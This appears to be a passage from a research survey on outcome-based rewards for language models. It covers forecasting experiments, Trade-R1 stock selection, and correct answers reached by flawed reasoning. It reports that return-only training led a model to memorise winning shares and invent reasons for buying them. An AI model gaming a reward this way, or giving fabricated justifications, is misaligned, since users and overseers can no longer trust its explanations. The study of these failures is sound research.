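Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, provide the closest test of the forecasting example. For each of about 9,400 Polymarket questions, a model wrote two forecasts, and DPO then trained it to prefer whichever had come closer to the outcome. On an event with probability 0.6, this ranking prefers 0.99 to 0.6 in 60% of cases and ignores how badly it misses in the others. To check whether the outcomes mattered, they also trained a control model on random rankings. These are the results for one of their two models on 2,300 later questions:

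| Version | Squared error below 0.05 | Squared error above 0.5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 7.5% | 0.212 |
| Random rankings | 23.1% | 7.6% | 0.212 |
| Rankings by outcome | 32.8% | 8.5% | 0.197 |

Very good and very bad scores both became more common, as expected with more confident forecasts, but the average score also improved. This is probably because many real questions are more predictable than the one in the example, and the original model was underconfident about them. The other model's results were similar. Rewarding closeness to a single outcome therefore does not always harm forecasts, even when it makes them more confident.

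Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the randomness of single outcomes impairs learning. A small model was trained on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, using each of three rewards. The first rewarded answers close to the correct number. The second treated the correct number as a percentage chance, drew a random outcome of 0 or 100 from it, and rewarded answers close to that outcome. The third rewarded only the right format. After 512 examples, the model gave the correct number 75% of the time with the first reward, about 65% with the second and 67.5% with the third.

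Training on random outcomes did no better than training on a format-only reward, which ignored the answer. Levy calls the random outcomes harmful, but their result is only one standard deviation below the format-only run. He also used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and later wrote that this weakens his results for outcome-based training. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of noisy labels from the effect of the algorithm's bias.

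Levy then used Polymarket prices as labels, since a price reflects many traders' estimates of an event's probability. After training, his small models matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, did. The comparison measured only closeness to the prices, so it does not show that his models predicted events better.

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose Chinese shares from daily news. The reward was the return over the next ten days relative to the market. In another version, a second model also scored whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed, and a high score increased the reward for gains and reduced the penalty for losses. The results cover July to October 2025.

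| Reward in training | Return in China | Return in the US | Reasoning score in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.6% | 16.9% | 0.90 |
| Market return | 37.6% | 12.6% | 0.44 |
| Market return adjusted for reasoning | 37.8% | 15.3% | 0.97 |

Training on returns alone made the reasoning much worse, and the model did worse than the original in the US market. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had memorised shares that did well during training and invented reasons for buying them. Adding the reasoning check fixed the explanations, partly because the last version was trained on the same score used to evaluate them. That version's US return was still below the original model's, but both figures have standard deviations of about 4 points and the test lasted only four months.

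The training data contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Each trading day produced 15 examples with different investment styles, but all 15 depended on the same market movements, so adding more styles would not average out that day's luck.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) similarly scores a forecasting agent's intermediate search and reasoning steps. One version of the agent was right on 27 of the 29 questions where it was at least 90% confident. How the agent organised its work also mattered, because the same kind of training made a simpler agent worse than its untrained base model on one test.

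### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Researchers have measured lucky answers more directly in mathematics. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct answers from various language models. The share stayed around 30% during training, even as the models became more accurate. These lucky answers helped the models improve quickly at first but held them back later.

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured how reliable correct answers were by keeping the first 90% of the reasoning and having the model finish it again several times. If the reasoning had already determined the answer, nearly all of these continuations should also have been correct. For short correct answers to hard problems, only 74% were. The checking program was almost perfect, so scoring errors do not explain the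 difference.

A yes-or-no label for correctness still tends to favour good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that training can reinforce a bias that happens to give the right answer. The argument also applies to reward tokens. If sound reasoning is right 95% of the time and guessing 25%, conditioning on a correct answer multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 3.8, so guesses slow the improvement but do not reverse it.

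A token for answers that are both correct and short could be more harmful, since Qian and colleagues found that short correct answers were the least reliable. They were criticizing reinforcement learning methods that reward brevity, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same problem occurs with reward tokens.

There is less evidence from conversations and tool use. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a language model that solved a box-pushing puzzle in three turns with plans that made no sense, and warns that such cases make it harder to tell useful plans from lucky ones. This is a single example of a guess that worked. There seems to be no direct test of whether conditioning on success favours lucky replies from users or tools.

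### Consequences for tagging

The most direct remedy is to average several outcomes before choosing the tag. Qian and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning by replacing each answer's reward with the average reward of eight continuations. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, one model reached 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for standard GRPO. The contest has 30 problems a year, so this gain is about one more problem solved. Extra computation does not explain it, since sampling eight times as many complete answers reached only 91.9%. Averaging just two continuations gave 94.6%. A second model improved by only one point over standard GRPO, and on one of two coding tests the method was not the best for either model.

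For ratings, a developer could ask several readers to score each answer and average their scores. Averaging reduces the noise in a reward and should do the same for a reward token, though this is an inference. It fails if the tag is too demanding. Suppose a bold and a cautious forecaster each predict ten independent events, each with probability 0.6. The bold forecaster has the lower average error only 17% of the time, compared with 60% for one event. But an average error below 0.05 requires being bold and right on all ten events, which a bold forecaster achieves 0.6% of the time. A model conditioned on an error that low would still always be bold.

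Developers should therefore avoid tags reserved for exceptional results. Russo's analysis and the forecasting example both support this, and the 2024 forecasting project limited extreme forecasts for the same reason. No experiment has compared moderate and extreme tags on text with noisy labels. The advice does not apply to scores that depend only on the text, such as Quark's toxicity scores.

Tagging with the expected reward would let the operator ask for the highest value. Experiments with games support this, and robots have learned from tags based partly on estimated values, but for text it remains an inference. Bereket and Leskovec point out that reliable probabilities may be unavailable, and that training on fixed estimates limits the model's chance to learn better ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* raises the concern that, for language agents, estimates that predict returns well overall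 may not rank the available actions correctly.

In conversations and tool use, developers can leave other parties' text out of the imitation loss, so that the model reads a customer's reply but does not learn to predict it. Otherwise, a success marker at the start of the earlier support conversation would teach the model to expect clear replies 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Russo's loss already excludes this text because it counts only the policy's own actions, but the effect on how much training rewards luck is untested. The exclusion also solves only part of the problem, because if the marker goes to exceptional results, training will still favor a risky opening that occasionally produces one.

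None of these measures helps when the authors knew more than the model does. If inside knowledge made their tips profitable on average, any tag based on average profit will favour their confident style. The developer would have to put the missing information into the text or leave those authors out.
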